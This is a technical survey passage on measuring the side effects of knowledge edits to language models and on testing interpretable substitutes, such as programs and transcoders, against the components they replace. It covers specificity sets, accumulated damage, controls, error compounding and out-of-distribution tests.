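An example with vectors of only two numbers shows what it can cost to protect a list of keys, as MEMIT and AlphaEdit do. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. The edit should make the key $k=(1,0)$ return $m=(0,1)$, so the output for $k$ has to move by $(-1,1)$. The smallest matrix that does this, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

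$$\Delta_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The key $(0.8,0.6)$ points in roughly the same direction as $k$, so its output also changes, by $(-0.8,0.8)$. The output for the key $(0,1)$ does not change because that key is at a right angle to $k$.

Now suppose the researcher puts $(0.8,0.6)$ on the protected list and demands no change there at all. The first column of the matrix has to stay the same, because it carries the edit. The second column must then cancel the unwanted movement, and only one matrix does so:

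$$\Delta_2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1.333\\1&-1.333\end{pmatrix}.$$

A test on the protected key now shows no damage, but the output for $(0,1)$, which the first edit left alone, moves by $(1.333,-1.333)$. The sum of the edit's squared entries has also grown from 2 to about 5.6. Both effects get larger as the protected key becomes more similar to the edited one. If the protected key were $(0.96,0.28)$, the output for $(0,1)$ would move by $(3.43,-3.43)$.

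The same thing can happen with longer vectors. Let $p$ be what remains of $k$ after subtracting its projection onto the space spanned by the protected keys. The smallest edit that leaves those keys alone moves the output for any other key $k'$ by

$$(m-Wk)\,\frac{p\cdot k'}{p\cdot p}.$$

If little of $k$ remains, $p$ is short and the edit has to be large. In two dimensions, only one direction was left for the change. Real keys have thousands of entries, and $p$ may point in a direction that ordinary text hardly ever produces, in which case the protection causes almost no damage elsewhere. A tester can check this only with inputs that weren't on the protected list. Specificity questions that resemble the protected sample will make the edit look safer than it is.

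### Choosing the non-target set

Four kinds of input are useful, because each can reveal damage that the others miss. *Near neighbours* share a subject, a relation or an old answer with the edited fact, like the question about Mike. The edit is most likely to affect these, because their keys probably resemble the edited one most. *Same-answer contexts* are unrelated sentences whose correct next word is one that the edit made more or less likely. *Random text* can reveal a general drift in the model's predictions, and *general benchmarks* test whether the model has kept abilities such as reasoning.

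Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) used the last three kinds together in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*. Their edits stop a model from reproducing passages of existing text, such as the rest of a novel's opening sentence. An MLP layer's output is a sum over many neurons, each of which contributes a fixed *output vector* multiplied by a number that depends on the input. The method, OVE, changes the output vectors of a few neurons so that they no longer favour certain words of the passage. Each new vector applies wherever its neuron is active, so an edit that suppresses a word in one passage may also suppress it elsewhere.

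They edited OLMo-7B separately for each of 634 passages and looked for damage at three levels:

1. For each suppressed word, they collected other sentences in which that word comes next and the unedited model predicts it correctly. They then counted how many of these predictions became wrong.
2. They measured the KL divergence in 20 random contexts per passage.
3. For 100 of the passages, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on three benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending), ARC-Challenge (school science) and a set of Wikidata questions.

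The table below compares two versions of OVE, limited to 5 or 20 vector changes per passage, with the earlier method REVS, which makes 376 on average. A passage counts as recoverable if any of 21 generated continuations closely matches the original.

| Method | Passages still recoverable | Same-word predictions broken | KL on random text | Largest benchmark change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVE, 5 changes | 24.5% | 19.3% | 0.0004 | −0.34 points |
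| OVE, 20 changes | 2.1% | 53.3% | 0.0023 | −0.55 points |
| REVS | 32.0% | 4.1% | 0.0001 | −0.20 points |

With 20 changes, OVE broke more than half of the same-word predictions, but no benchmark score changed by more than 0.55 points, so running only the benchmarks would not have revealed this damage.

Different methods can also do best at different levels. One variant of OVE suppresses the word and also makes the model more likely to end the text at that point. With 5 changes, it broke 8.8% of the same-word predictions, less than half as many as the main version, but its KL divergence on random text was seven times as large. Good results on one model also may not carry over to another. REVS did little harm to OLMo-7B, but on Llama2-7B its KL divergence on random text was 1.06 nats and accuracy on the Wikidata questions fell by 8.8 points. Hakimi and colleagues hadn't tuned its settings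 for Llama2-7B, so better settings might do less harm.

None of these tests uses distorted or unusual inputs, and an edit could make a model worse at handling them. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) examined this in image models in *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*. One of their edits taught a model to recognise vehicles on snow. They tested edited models on corrupted versions of the original task's photographs, such as blurred ones, and separately on corrupted versions of the images the edit was about. Every editing method they tested tended to make the models less robust. Methods that could change only a small fraction of the weights generally did less harm to the original task, though the harm also depended on which layer they changed.

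### Damage from many edits

Keeping a model up to date by editing it means making many edits to the same weights. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) cite studies from 2024 that found that small weight changes could make a model's text less coherent and that ROME could make a model collapse. One of those studies traced the collapses to excessively large weight updates. Another introduced RECT, which limits the size of the update.

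Ren and colleagues ran longer tests, including one on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. After 100 edits with ROME or RECT, its accuracy on reasoning benchmarks fell almost to zero, while AlphaEdit left its accuracy almost unchanged. But on unrelated ZsRE questions, a long run of AlphaEdit edits lowered the score from 15.5% to 8.0%, and a single ROME edit lowered it to 3.0%. They define this score as agreement with the unedited model, but the unedited model would then score 100%, so the 15.5% must come from comparison with an answer key. The fall to 8.0% therefore probably understates how many answers changed.

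Hakimi and colleagues measured how damage builds up by editing OLMo-7B for 100 passages in a row without restoring the weights. They did this three times, with the passages in a different order each time. Before any edits, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 16.59. The table gives the increase in perplexity, averaged over the three orders.

| Passages edited | OVE, 5 changes | OVE, 20 changes | REVS |
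|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.27 | +0.88 | +0.01 |
| 25 | +0.93 | +2.26 | +0.59 |
| 50 | +1.30 | +3.21 | +0.98 |
| 100 | +52.88 | +255.17 | +2.10 |

A test that stopped at 50 passages would have shown only mild, gradual harm. By 100 passages, OVE with 5 changes per passage had lowered the model's score by 14.8 points on HellaSwag and 15.3 points on the Wikidata questions. Over the same range, the share of passages it suppressed under ordinary decoding rose from 92% to 98%, so measuring efficacy alone would have shown steady improvement.

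The three orders also gave very different results, which the averages don't show. With 5 changes per passage, the final increases in perplexity were 1.5, 49.5 and 107.7. With 20 changes, they were 8.1, 9.9 and 747.4. Order can matter because OVE chooses neurons using the model as already edited, so each edit affects which neurons later edits change. A single run of 100 edits could therefore have ended with either mild or severe damage.

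After 100 passages, OVE with 5 changes per passage had moved the output vectors about four times as far from their original values as REVS had, despite making far fewer changes. A method can therefore alter few weights and still change them a lot, which limits what we can conclude from Brown and colleagues' finding that restricted edits do less harm.

### A geometric explanation and its assumptions

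Ren and colleagues suggest that edits do so much damage because a model's internal vectors vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. To find these directions, they collect $n$ vectors at one layer, subtract the average, and apply a singular value decomposition. This gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value $\sigma_k$. The typical size of the vectors along direction $k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$. If an edit shifts a vector by $c_k$ in that direction, the relative change is

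$$R_k=\frac{\sqrt n\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

When $R_k$ is greater than 1, the shift is larger than the normal variation in that direction. A shift of the same size gives a larger $R_k$ where $\sigma_k$ is small. If $T$ edits all push the same way, $R_k$ becomes $T$ times as large. Ren and colleagues propose that these distortions spread through later layers and harm unrelated answers.

In layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, measured on 100,000 inputs, the typical size is about 1.7 along the strongest direction and about 0.00000002 along the weakest. A shift of 0.04 is roughly 2% of the typical size along the strongest direction and nearly two million times the typical size along the weakest. The second ratio is so large because its denominator is tiny, and it implies damage only if later layers rely on the weak directions. Ren and colleagues say explicitly that they don't assume these directions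 carry meaning. Their account rests on three other assumptions, and their own measurements give each one mixed support.

The first is *dimensional collapse*, where the vectors vary very little in many of the available directions. The usual measure is the effective rank, which estimates the number of directions in which they vary substantially. In the reported layers between 5 and 25 of the same model, it is between 76% and 80% of the 4,096 dimensions. It falls to 50% in layer 30 and 25% in layer 31. Locate-then-edit methods usually change layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B, where the collapse is mild, although the effects carry through to the last layers. The extremely small singular values are weaker evidence of collapse than they look, because they could be rounding errors if the computation used ordinary single precision. In layer 20, for example, the smallest is about a hundred-millionth of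 the largest.

The second assumption is that a single edit shifts the vectors only slightly. In layer 10, the average shift after one edit had a length of 1.79, nearly twice the vectors' typical size along the strongest direction. The whole vector may be much longer than that, so the shift could still be small in proportion. AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME also produced the same average shift to two decimal places in each reported layer from 10 to 30, which is unexpected because they change the weights differently. Part of the measured shift may therefore come from some other difference between the two runs. Measuring the unedited model twice would be a simple way to check this.

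The third assumption is that the directions stay fixed. Ren and colleagues found that the weak ones drift quickly as edits accumulate, so the prediction that $R_k$ grows in proportion to $T$ fails for the directions it was meant to describe. They argue that the drift makes real damage worse than predicted. That may be true, but the account then no longer predicts how fast the damage grows.

Ren and colleagues also compared $R_k$ with the edited model's scores as edits accumulated. The rank correlation with the score on unrelated questions was −0.91 for ROME, −0.73 for MEMIT and 0.03 for AlphaEdit. Even the strong correlations are hard to interpret, because the distortion and the damage both increase with the number of edits and would be correlated even if neither caused the other. A better experiment would shift the vectors by a fixed amount along weak directions only, then along strong ones,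 and compare how many answers change. Ren and colleagues call their account a falsifiable hypothesis, and the evidence so far does little to confirm it.

### Which facts are most at risk

An edit may damage some facts more than others. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a graph of 432,562 facts, each linking two entities, such as France and Paris. They call a fact popular if many other facts in the graph have the same answer. They trained four models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, on false replacements for selected facts. They then measured the *flip rate*, which is the share of previously correct answers about facts one to five links from the replaced ones that became wrong.

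In all four models, popular facts flipped more often than rare ones. False updates to popular facts also tended to cause more flips elsewhere, though this pattern was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B. Confusion between similar names accounts for little of this, because the updated and affected entities had nearly identical names in less than 1% of pairs, although 63.5% of facts flipped in those cases.

The evidence that the errors spread along the links is weaker. In one experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, the flip rate was 93.9% one link away and still 74.6% five links away. In another, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 CounterFact facts into the same model, and 89.9% of the facts they tested flipped even though these shared no entity with the written ones. The edits therefore seem to have damaged the model's factual recall in general. Zhang and colleagues also used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains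 small added matrices, so popular facts may not be equally vulnerable to locate-then-edit methods. It would still be sensible to include both popular and rare facts in a non-target set and report them separately, since an average over mostly rare facts could hide damage to popular ones.

### Methods meant to prevent the damage

Some methods restrict the weight change. RECT limits its size, and PRUNE restrains the disturbance that successive edits cause. When Liu and colleagues wrote 2,000 ZsRE facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct at once, the two methods did practically no better than plain MEMIT. The edited model kept its original top token on 46.6% of non-target questions with RECT, 46.2% with PRUNE and 46.0% with MEMIT. PRUNE is designed for edits made one after another, so this test may not show its benefit.

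Other methods rehearse old knowledge during the update. PopAnchor, which Zhang and colleagues derived from their findings, penalises the KL divergence between the original and updated models on a small set of popular facts. With Qwen3.5-9B, it lowered the average flip rate on their graph from 79.8% to 68.0%. Rehearsing rare facts lowered it to 71.6%, and rehearsing randomly chosen facts lowered it to 74.7%. The gain from choosing popular facts is modest, and most of the tested facts still flipped. PopAnchor did better after updates from MQuAKE, where the flip rate was 41.4%, compared with 89.7% without rehearsal.

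The most reliable protection so far is to leave the weights alone. GRACE and SCR both do this, and SCR instead retrieves relevant new facts as text and puts them before the question. In Ren and colleagues' long run of edits on the DeepSeek model, both methods scored 15.5% on unrelated questions, the same as the unedited model. However, GRACE answered only 3% of reworded questions correctly, also the same as before editing, so its specificity was good because its edits hardly applied beyond their original wording. SCR answered 90% of the reworded questions correctly. Three of the paper's five authors also developed SCR, so an independent comparison would be useful. Retrieval also slows every query, and the model doesn't receive the new fact if the system fails to find it.

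## Replacing a component with an interpretable substitute

Unlike a targeted edit, a substitute such as the bracket program should not change any of the model's answers, so any text can serve as a test. A good result is hard to interpret, because it may mean that the program captured what the head did, or only that the head had little effect on the answers.

### The replacement test

The test has four steps:

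1. Record. The researcher runs the original model on a sample of text and stores what goes into the component and what comes out.
2. Fit. The researcher writes or trains a substitute that turns the recorded inputs into something close to the recorded outputs.
3. Insert. When the model runs on new text, the substitute computes the component's output, and later layers receive that instead of the original.
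4. Compare. The researcher runs the original and the changed model on the same text and measures the difference.

Researchers can compare at two places. A *local* comparison gives the component and the substitute the same input and looks at their outputs. If a layer returns $y$ and the substitute returns $\hat y$, the usual measure is the *fraction of variance unexplained*,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\hat y\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\bar y\|^2},$$

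where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test text and $\bar y$ is the layer's average output. A perfect substitute scores 0. One that always returns the average, which amounts to mean-ablation, scores 1. An *end-to-end* comparison runs the whole model with the substitute in place and compares the final predictions, for example by KL divergence.

A good result on one comparison doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. Suppose an MLP layer's output has two parts. The first has a variance of 100, and later layers don't use it. The second has a variance of 1 and determines which bracket the model closes. A substitute that reproduces the first part perfectly and always returns the average of the second has an FVU of about 1%, but it removes the information the model needs to close the right bracket. A substitute that does the reverse has an FVU of about 99% and leaves every prediction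 unchanged.

Real models can behave a little like this. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. At one place in the model, the direction with the largest variance had almost no effect on the output after the first token. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct the vectors used 593 of its learned directions on a cluster around that high-variance direction, while one also trained to preserve the model's output used two.

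### Python programs in place of attention heads

Hayes and colleagues applied the replacement test to attention patterns in four language models: BERT-base (144 heads), GPT-2-small (144), TinyLlama-1.1B (704) and Llama-3.2-3B (672). They recorded the patterns on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. For each head, they put the strongest 2.5% of its attention weights into a prompt and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write a Python function that takes a sentence and returns the full table of weights. They scored the function, showed Claude the function's best and worst cases, and let it revise the code once. They added whichever version scored better on held-out stories to the library. Writing programs for all 1,664 heads cost about $150.

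The score is the *intersection over union* (IoU) of the head's weights $A$ and the program's weights $\hat A$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,\hat A)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}.$$

At each position, the head's weights and the program's weights each sum to one. If a share $s$ of the program's weight overlaps with the head's, the IoU is $s/(2-s)$, so an IoU of 0.7 means that about 82% of the weight overlaps.

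Hayes and colleagues then scored each head against the other programs in its model's library and kept the best match. The best program was one written for a different head in 95.8% of cases in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama. In TinyLlama, this search raised the average IoU from 0.28 to 0.67. The programs therefore seem to describe patterns that many heads share, such as attending to the first token, more than they describe individual heads. The averages for the best programs are higher in the main text (0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.69 for GPT-2) than in the appendix (0.67 and 0.61), and the paper does not explain the difference.

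A program can also have a high IoU with a head and still lose what the head contributes. Suppose the bracket head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token of the text and 0.1 on the open bracket. A program that always attends to the first token has an IoU of 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. But if the head's $W_V$ maps the first token's vector to nearly zero, all the useful information comes from the bracket, and the program loses it.

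To test what the programs preserve, Hayes and colleagues inserted them into the models in place of heads, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on TinyStories, the kind of text they had used to write the programs, rose by as little as 16% on average, or about 0.15 nats of extra loss per token. Programs with a higher IoU tended to do less harm.

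They also tested the changed models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover science questions and everyday reasoning about objects, people and causes. Scores did not fall significantly until they had replaced more than 30–40% of the heads. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the method captures almost all of what those heads do. But each benchmark score is based on only 200 questions. For an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a small loss could easily go unnoticed. Deleting the same heads instead of replacing them reveals a bigger problem.

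### Deleted heads and wrong programs

In GPT-2, deleting heads gave nearly the same benchmark scores as replacing them with programs in the same order, until about half of the heads were gone. In TinyLlama, this held until about a third were gone. The benchmark questions therefore hardly depend on those heads, and the scores give little reason to think that the programs captured what the heads do.

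The perplexity results support the programs more strongly. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, inserting programs raised perplexity less than deletion did at every level tested. TinyLlama is the exception already described.

The order of replacement partly explains these results. Heads that attend mostly to the first token are easy to imitate, so they have a high IoU and are replaced first, but they probably contribute almost nothing. Starting with the heads whose deletion does the most harm would test whether the programs can replace heads that matter to the model's performance.

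Hayes and colleagues had sorted the programs into six categories by function. In the second control, they gave each head a random program from a category other than its own. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced. With a quarter of its heads replaced this way, TinyLlama scored close to chance, with 25.5% on ARC-Easy, which usually offers four choices, and 48.0% on PIQA, which offers two.

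This control shows that not just any program will work, but it is easy to beat. Deletion did much less harm than a wrong program, so a program could outperform the wrong ones just by doing little harm. Hayes and colleagues also checked whether programs from different categories produced clearly different patterns, and they did not in any of the three models. A harder control would give every head a program that always attends to the first token. If the chosen programs did no better than that, the details of their code would not matter to the result.

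These tests leave the rest of the model unmodified, so their results also don't extend to experiments that change another part of it. A real head computes its pattern from the residual vectors, while a program computes it from the text alone. If the researcher alters an earlier layer, the head's pattern may change in response, but the program's can't.

### Transcoders and replacement models

For MLP layers, the most common substitute is a *transcoder*. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, define it as

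$$z = \text{Top-}K(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat y = W_D z + b_D .$$

The matrix $W_E$ and the offsets $b_E$ turn the layer's input $x$ into a long list of numbers, one for each *feature*. Top-$K$ keeps the $K$ largest and sets the others to zero. Each remaining feature adds its own fixed direction, a column of $W_D$, to the output. Only a few features are active at once, so a researcher can look at when each is active and what it adds.

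Lin and colleagues trained transcoders for Leela Chess Zero, a chess-playing transformer in which each token stands for a square of the board. One feature in the first layer was active on every square that held an opponent's knight and on no others. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature or neuron responded to one kind of situation. On a scale from 1 to 5, transcoder features averaged 4.15 and the original MLP neurons averaged 2.05. These ratings show that people find the features easier to interpret, but they do not measure whether the transcoder does the layer's job.

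Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with transcoders produces a *replacement model*. Many replacement models use *cross-layer transcoders*, in which a feature computed at one layer can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Researchers use two versions of a replacement model, only one of which tests the transcoders.

The first is a *local replacement model*, built for a single prompt. It reuses the attention patterns and normalisation values from the original model's run on that prompt. At each layer and position, it adds an *error node* containing the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's. The local model therefore matches the original exactly on that prompt, however poor the transcoders are. Even transcoders that always returned zero would give an exact match, because the error nodes would then contain the complete MLP outputs.

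The *replacement score* is more informative. It is the share of influence from input to output, weighted by strength, that runs through features rather than error nodes. Shi and colleagues cite scores from an 18-layer language model of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for separate transcoders of the same total size. Even with the cross-layer transcoder, 39% of the influence runs through error nodes, which nobody has explained.

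The second version leaves out the error nodes, so the model has to run on the transcoders' output. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), full replacement with cross-layer transcoders keeps the original top prediction on only about half of prompts from the Pile, a large text collection. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement version of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, measured on small sets of prompts from the study's own tasks. The two figures come from different models, transcoders and texts, so neither is a general rate for transcoders.

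How good a replacement looks also depends on how much change is tolerated. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in FLUX.1 [schnell], a text-to-image model, without error correction. In the published examples, the new images kept the layout, object placement and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. These results would support a claim that the replacements preserve composition and refute a claim that they preserve fine detail.

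### When local and end-to-end scores disagree

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared transcoders with a much simpler substitute, the original MLP layer with most of its neurons set to zero. A neuron here is one of the numbers the layer computes between its input and output. For each token, they kept only the most active neurons, typically 32 to 128.

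Pruning alone worked badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the KL divergence was high and the FVU was above 1, meaning the pruned layer's output was further from the original than a constant average would have been. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear correction for each layer's pruned output. With this correction, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but their FVU was still substantially higher, so they reproduced the layers' outputs less accurately. The same pattern appeared in other models.

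A low FVU supports the claim that the substitute's output is numerically close to the original layer's output on the tested inputs. Using a transcoder's weights to describe the layer's computation requires at least that. A low KL divergence supports the claim that the model's predictions stay nearly the same when the substitutes replace the original layers, which matters when using the replacement model to explain or predict behaviour. It doesn't show that the internal computation is the same, because a substitute can compute the right output in a different way.

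Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture has no bearing on the model's behaviour. As further support, they report that letting the correction also use the layer's input improved reconstruction (FVU) but not the model's predictions (KL divergence). According to the main text, such additions closed part of the gap to the transcoders, but according to the appendix, this one gave the neurons a lower FVU than the transcoders.

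However, the comparison isn't quite even. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the corrections on FineWeb, a collection of web text, partly to minimise KL divergence, and measured the results on the same collection. Standard transcoders learn to reconstruct a layer's output and receive no such training. Some of the neurons' advantage may therefore come from the training goal or from familiarity with the test text. Adding the same kind of correction to the transcoders, and testing both on another collection, would show how much of the advantage is due to the neurons themselves.

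### How errors compound across layers

A substitute that works well alone can fail when neighbouring components are replaced too. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) measured this in CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions of each category. CLIP's image network cuts the image into square patches and treats each as a token. It adds another token, the *CLS token*, to collect information about the whole image, and takes its output from that token after the last layer.

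Chatzoudis and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for the network's 12 MLP layers, numbered 0 to 11. Averaged over layers, the transcoders explained about 85–95% of the variance, depending on the network, the images and the type of transcoder. They then replaced longer and longer runs of layers, always ending with layer 11. The table shows results for the ViT-B/32 version of the network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The original network classifies 61.65% of these photographs correctly.

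| Tokens affected | Layers replaced | Change in accuracy (points) | Predictions changed | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 10–11 | −0.13 | 2.5% | 0.002 |
| Patches | 7–11 | +0.05 | 15.0% | 0.079 |
| Patches | 0–11 | −11.1 | 35.2% | 0.412 |
| CLS | 10–11 | −0.07 | 7.2% | 0.018 |
| CLS | 7–11 | +0.01 | 9.5% | 0.030 |
| CLS | 0–11 | +0.07 | 10.4% | 0.034 |

Patching all 12 layers with transcoders makes the KL divergence about 200 times as large as patching only the last two, and it changes more than a third of the predictions. Someone measuring only accuracy would have noticed the problem late, because accuracy is practically unchanged with layers 7–11 replaced, even though 15% of the predictions differ from the original ones.

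The first row overstates the evidence for the late-layer transcoders. After layer 11, the network reads only the CLS token, so changes to the patches at that layer cannot affect the answer, and replacing the patches' MLP there alone leaves accuracy at exactly 61.65%. The value of 0.002 therefore reflects only the replacement at layer 10, where a change to the patches can influence the answer through only one more attention layer. Deleting the same MLP outputs would show whether the transcoder is responsible for this result.

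Errors grow partly because Chatzoudis and colleagues trained the transcoders on inputs from the original network, but during the test every transcoder after the first receives inputs that earlier ones have altered. Teacher forcing creates the same mismatch in tests of edited language models.

A short calculation separates the sources of error. Leave out attention, and write $x_\ell$ for the original model's vector at layer $\ell$, $x'_\ell$ for the vector in the replacement model, and $e_\ell = x'_\ell - x_\ell$ for the difference. If $M_\ell$ is the original MLP and $S_\ell$ its substitute, then

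$$e_{\ell+1} = e_\ell + \bigl[S_\ell(x_\ell)-M_\ell(x_\ell)\bigr] + \bigl[S_\ell(x'_\ell)-S_\ell(x_\ell)\bigr].$$

The first term is the error from earlier layers, which the residual stream carries forward. A local comparison measures the first bracket, which is the substitute's error on original inputs, but not the second, which is the substitute's response to the altered input.

Suppose the first bracket never has a length above $\varepsilon$ and the second is never more than $L$ times as long as $e_\ell$. After $n$ replaced layers, the error is then at most

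$$\varepsilon\,\frac{(1+L)^n-1}{L}.$$

With $L=0.2$, this limit is $2.2\varepsilon$ after two layers and about $40\varepsilon$ after twelve, so a small error in each layer can become a large one at the end. This is a worst case, and the actual error may be smaller because errors can partly cancel and later layers may be insensitive to some of them.

There is some evidence that transcoders respond differently to input changes than the layers they replace. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the two in Gemma 3 4B, which are tables of how much each output number changes when an input number changes slightly. The similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean that the tables were proportional. This shows that accurate outputs on recorded inputs are weak evidence of accurate outputs on altered ones, but it doesn't prove that the same difference causes the failures in CLIP.

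Errors compound much less in the CLS rows. When transcoders handle only that token, replacing all 12 layers gives a KL divergence of 0.034. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that the CLS token draws on many layers, so an error in any one of them matters less. Another possible reason is that the patches still go through the original MLPs, and the CLS token keeps receiving information from those patches through attention.

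The damage also varies between networks. On ImageNet-100, another set of photographs, replacing every MLP for all tokens with one type of transcoder lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 80.4% to 71.6%, but lowered that of ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, only from 84.3% to 83.1%. Cross-layer transcoders did not prevent errors from compounding either. After full replacement on CIFAR-100, ViT-B/32 scored 51.1% with cross-layer transcoders and 53.9% with single-layer ones.

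### Controls for a replacement claim

Suppose a researcher reports that the bracket program can replace its head because the model's loss on Java code rises only from 2.00 to 2.02. To interpret that figure, the researcher also has to delete the head. A common way to combine the three measurements is the *loss recovered*,

$$\frac{L_{\text{deleted}}-L_{\text{substitute}}}{L_{\text{deleted}}-L_{\text{original}}}.$$

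The program recovers 80% of the damage if deletion raises the loss to 2.10, but none of it if deletion raises the loss only to 2.02. The score also depends on the type of deletion, so studies have to state which type they used. If setting the head's output to zero raises the loss to 3.00, while fixing the output at its average raises the loss to 2.10, the same program scores 98% by the first method and 80% by the second. Shi and colleagues warn that published studies use both methods and that the resulting scores are not comparable.

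The next control is a deliberately wrong substitute, which should differ from the proposed one only in the part of the claim under test. For the bracket head, this could be a program that attends to the most recent opening bracket even if that bracket has already been closed. If this program does as well as the proposed substitute, the test gives no evidence that the head tracks which brackets are still open.

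A researcher can compare a learned substitute with a version in which part is left random and only the rest is trained. Shi and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders trained this way, which scored 0.87 on an automated test of how well a short description predicts when a feature is active. Fully trained ones scored 0.90, so a high score on this test is weak evidence about the directions that training found.

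The researcher should also replace different numbers of components and plot the results next to those for deletion. Testing only one number doesn't show where the substitutes begin to do better than deletion. The researcher should state the order of replacement, because replacing the most dispensable heads first delays any visible failure.

Replacing components one at a time and replacing them together can lead to opposite conclusions. If two heads back each other up and the programs for both are wrong, only replacing both heads reveals the failure. Substitutes trained together can pass a joint test but fail individually, because one may learn to correct another's errors. A claim about one head therefore needs a test that replaces only that head, preferably repeated with its backups ablated. To show that transcoders can stand in for all of a model's MLP layers, researchers need to replace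 all the layers at once, without error nodes.

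## Testing a substitute on domains it was not fitted to

A substitute can match its component on every text that resembles the fitting data and still fail elsewhere. The bracket program that stores only the last three open brackets agrees with its head on all Java functions nested at most three deep. Testing it on a million more such functions would not reveal that it can fail on deeper nesting. The test would need to include functions nested more than three deep.

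### Four sources of test inputs

A *held-out sample* comes from the same source as the fitting data but contains none of the same texts. For the bracket program, it could be other functions from the same Java projects. If the program disagrees with the component it replaces on these functions, it matches the examples its author looked at but not similar code. Even if the two agree, the program may still rely on something that is true of the whole source, such as shallow nesting.

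A *new domain* is a different kind of text from the one the substitute was fitted to, such as JavaScript or financial reports. Testing on a new domain shows whether the substitute still matches the original component. But vocabulary, length and layout change together, so it is rarely clear what caused a failure.

A *systematic shift* moves one property of the inputs outside the range of the fitting data. The inputs may be longer or more deeply nested, or they may combine familiar parts in new ways. If agreement falls sharply between nesting depths three and four, the added depth is the likely cause.

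A tester can also search for the inputs on which the original and changed models differ most. This can find failures too rare to turn up in a small random sample, but it doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, where test inputs have a different distribution from training inputs, from semantic shift, where the relation between inputs and correct labels changes. Only covariate shift matters for a substitute, because the substitute's correct answer is whatever the original model outputs, and that doesn't change for a given input.

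The kind of unfamiliar input also matters. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns against treating artificial inputs, unlike anything the model normally processes, as equivalent to real categories left out of training. For example, a feature meant to detect dogs may correctly stay inactive on random noise and still miss most photographs of an unfamiliar breed.

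### Why the original model has to run on the same inputs

As with edits, equal accuracy doesn't show that two models behave alike. If the original model and the changed one each choose the right closing bracket 75% of the time, they may agree on anywhere from half of the new inputs to all of them. The tester has to run both models on the same inputs and compare their answers.

A substitute can also fail by performing better than the original. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that features from sparse autoencoders gave better accuracy on out-of-distribution images than the image models' original vectors did. This is useful for building a classifier, but it means that the features and the original vectors lead to different answers on some images, so the features may not show accurately what the original vectors encode.

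### The bracket-language experiment

The argument for testing substitutes this way comes from 2024 experiments by Friedman and colleagues. Their main artificial language has 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on 200,000 sentences of this language. The first layer computes each position's nesting depth, and the second uses that depth to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket. They scored the models on closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket.

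They simplified only the second layer's head. At each position, a head computes a *query* vector and a *key* vector. It gives an earlier position more weight the larger the dot product of the current query with that position's key. Friedman and colleagues simplified this calculation in three ways:

- *Projection.* They collected queries and keys from 1,000 training sentences, applied a singular value decomposition, and kept only the strongest few directions.
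- *Clustering.* They sorted the same vectors into groups and replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
- *One-hot attention.* They gave all the weight to the position with the highest score. This involves no fitting to data.

They compared each simplified model with the original using the same-prediction rate and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' attention patterns. This divergence is the average KL divergence of each pattern from the midpoint between them.

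The test sentences varied in structure and depth. A sentence's structure is its sequence of opening and closing brackets, regardless of type, so `([])` and `{()}` have the same structure. One test set used structures that occurred in training, with different bracket types. Two others used new structures, one in shorter sentences and one in longer sentences. The last set came from a language with brackets nested up to 20 deep.

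The model, when projected from 32 dimensions to four, closely matched the original on familiar structures but not on new ones, which the original handled well. Clustering produced a similar gap. Judging the original by these simplified versions would therefore underestimate how well it handles new structures.

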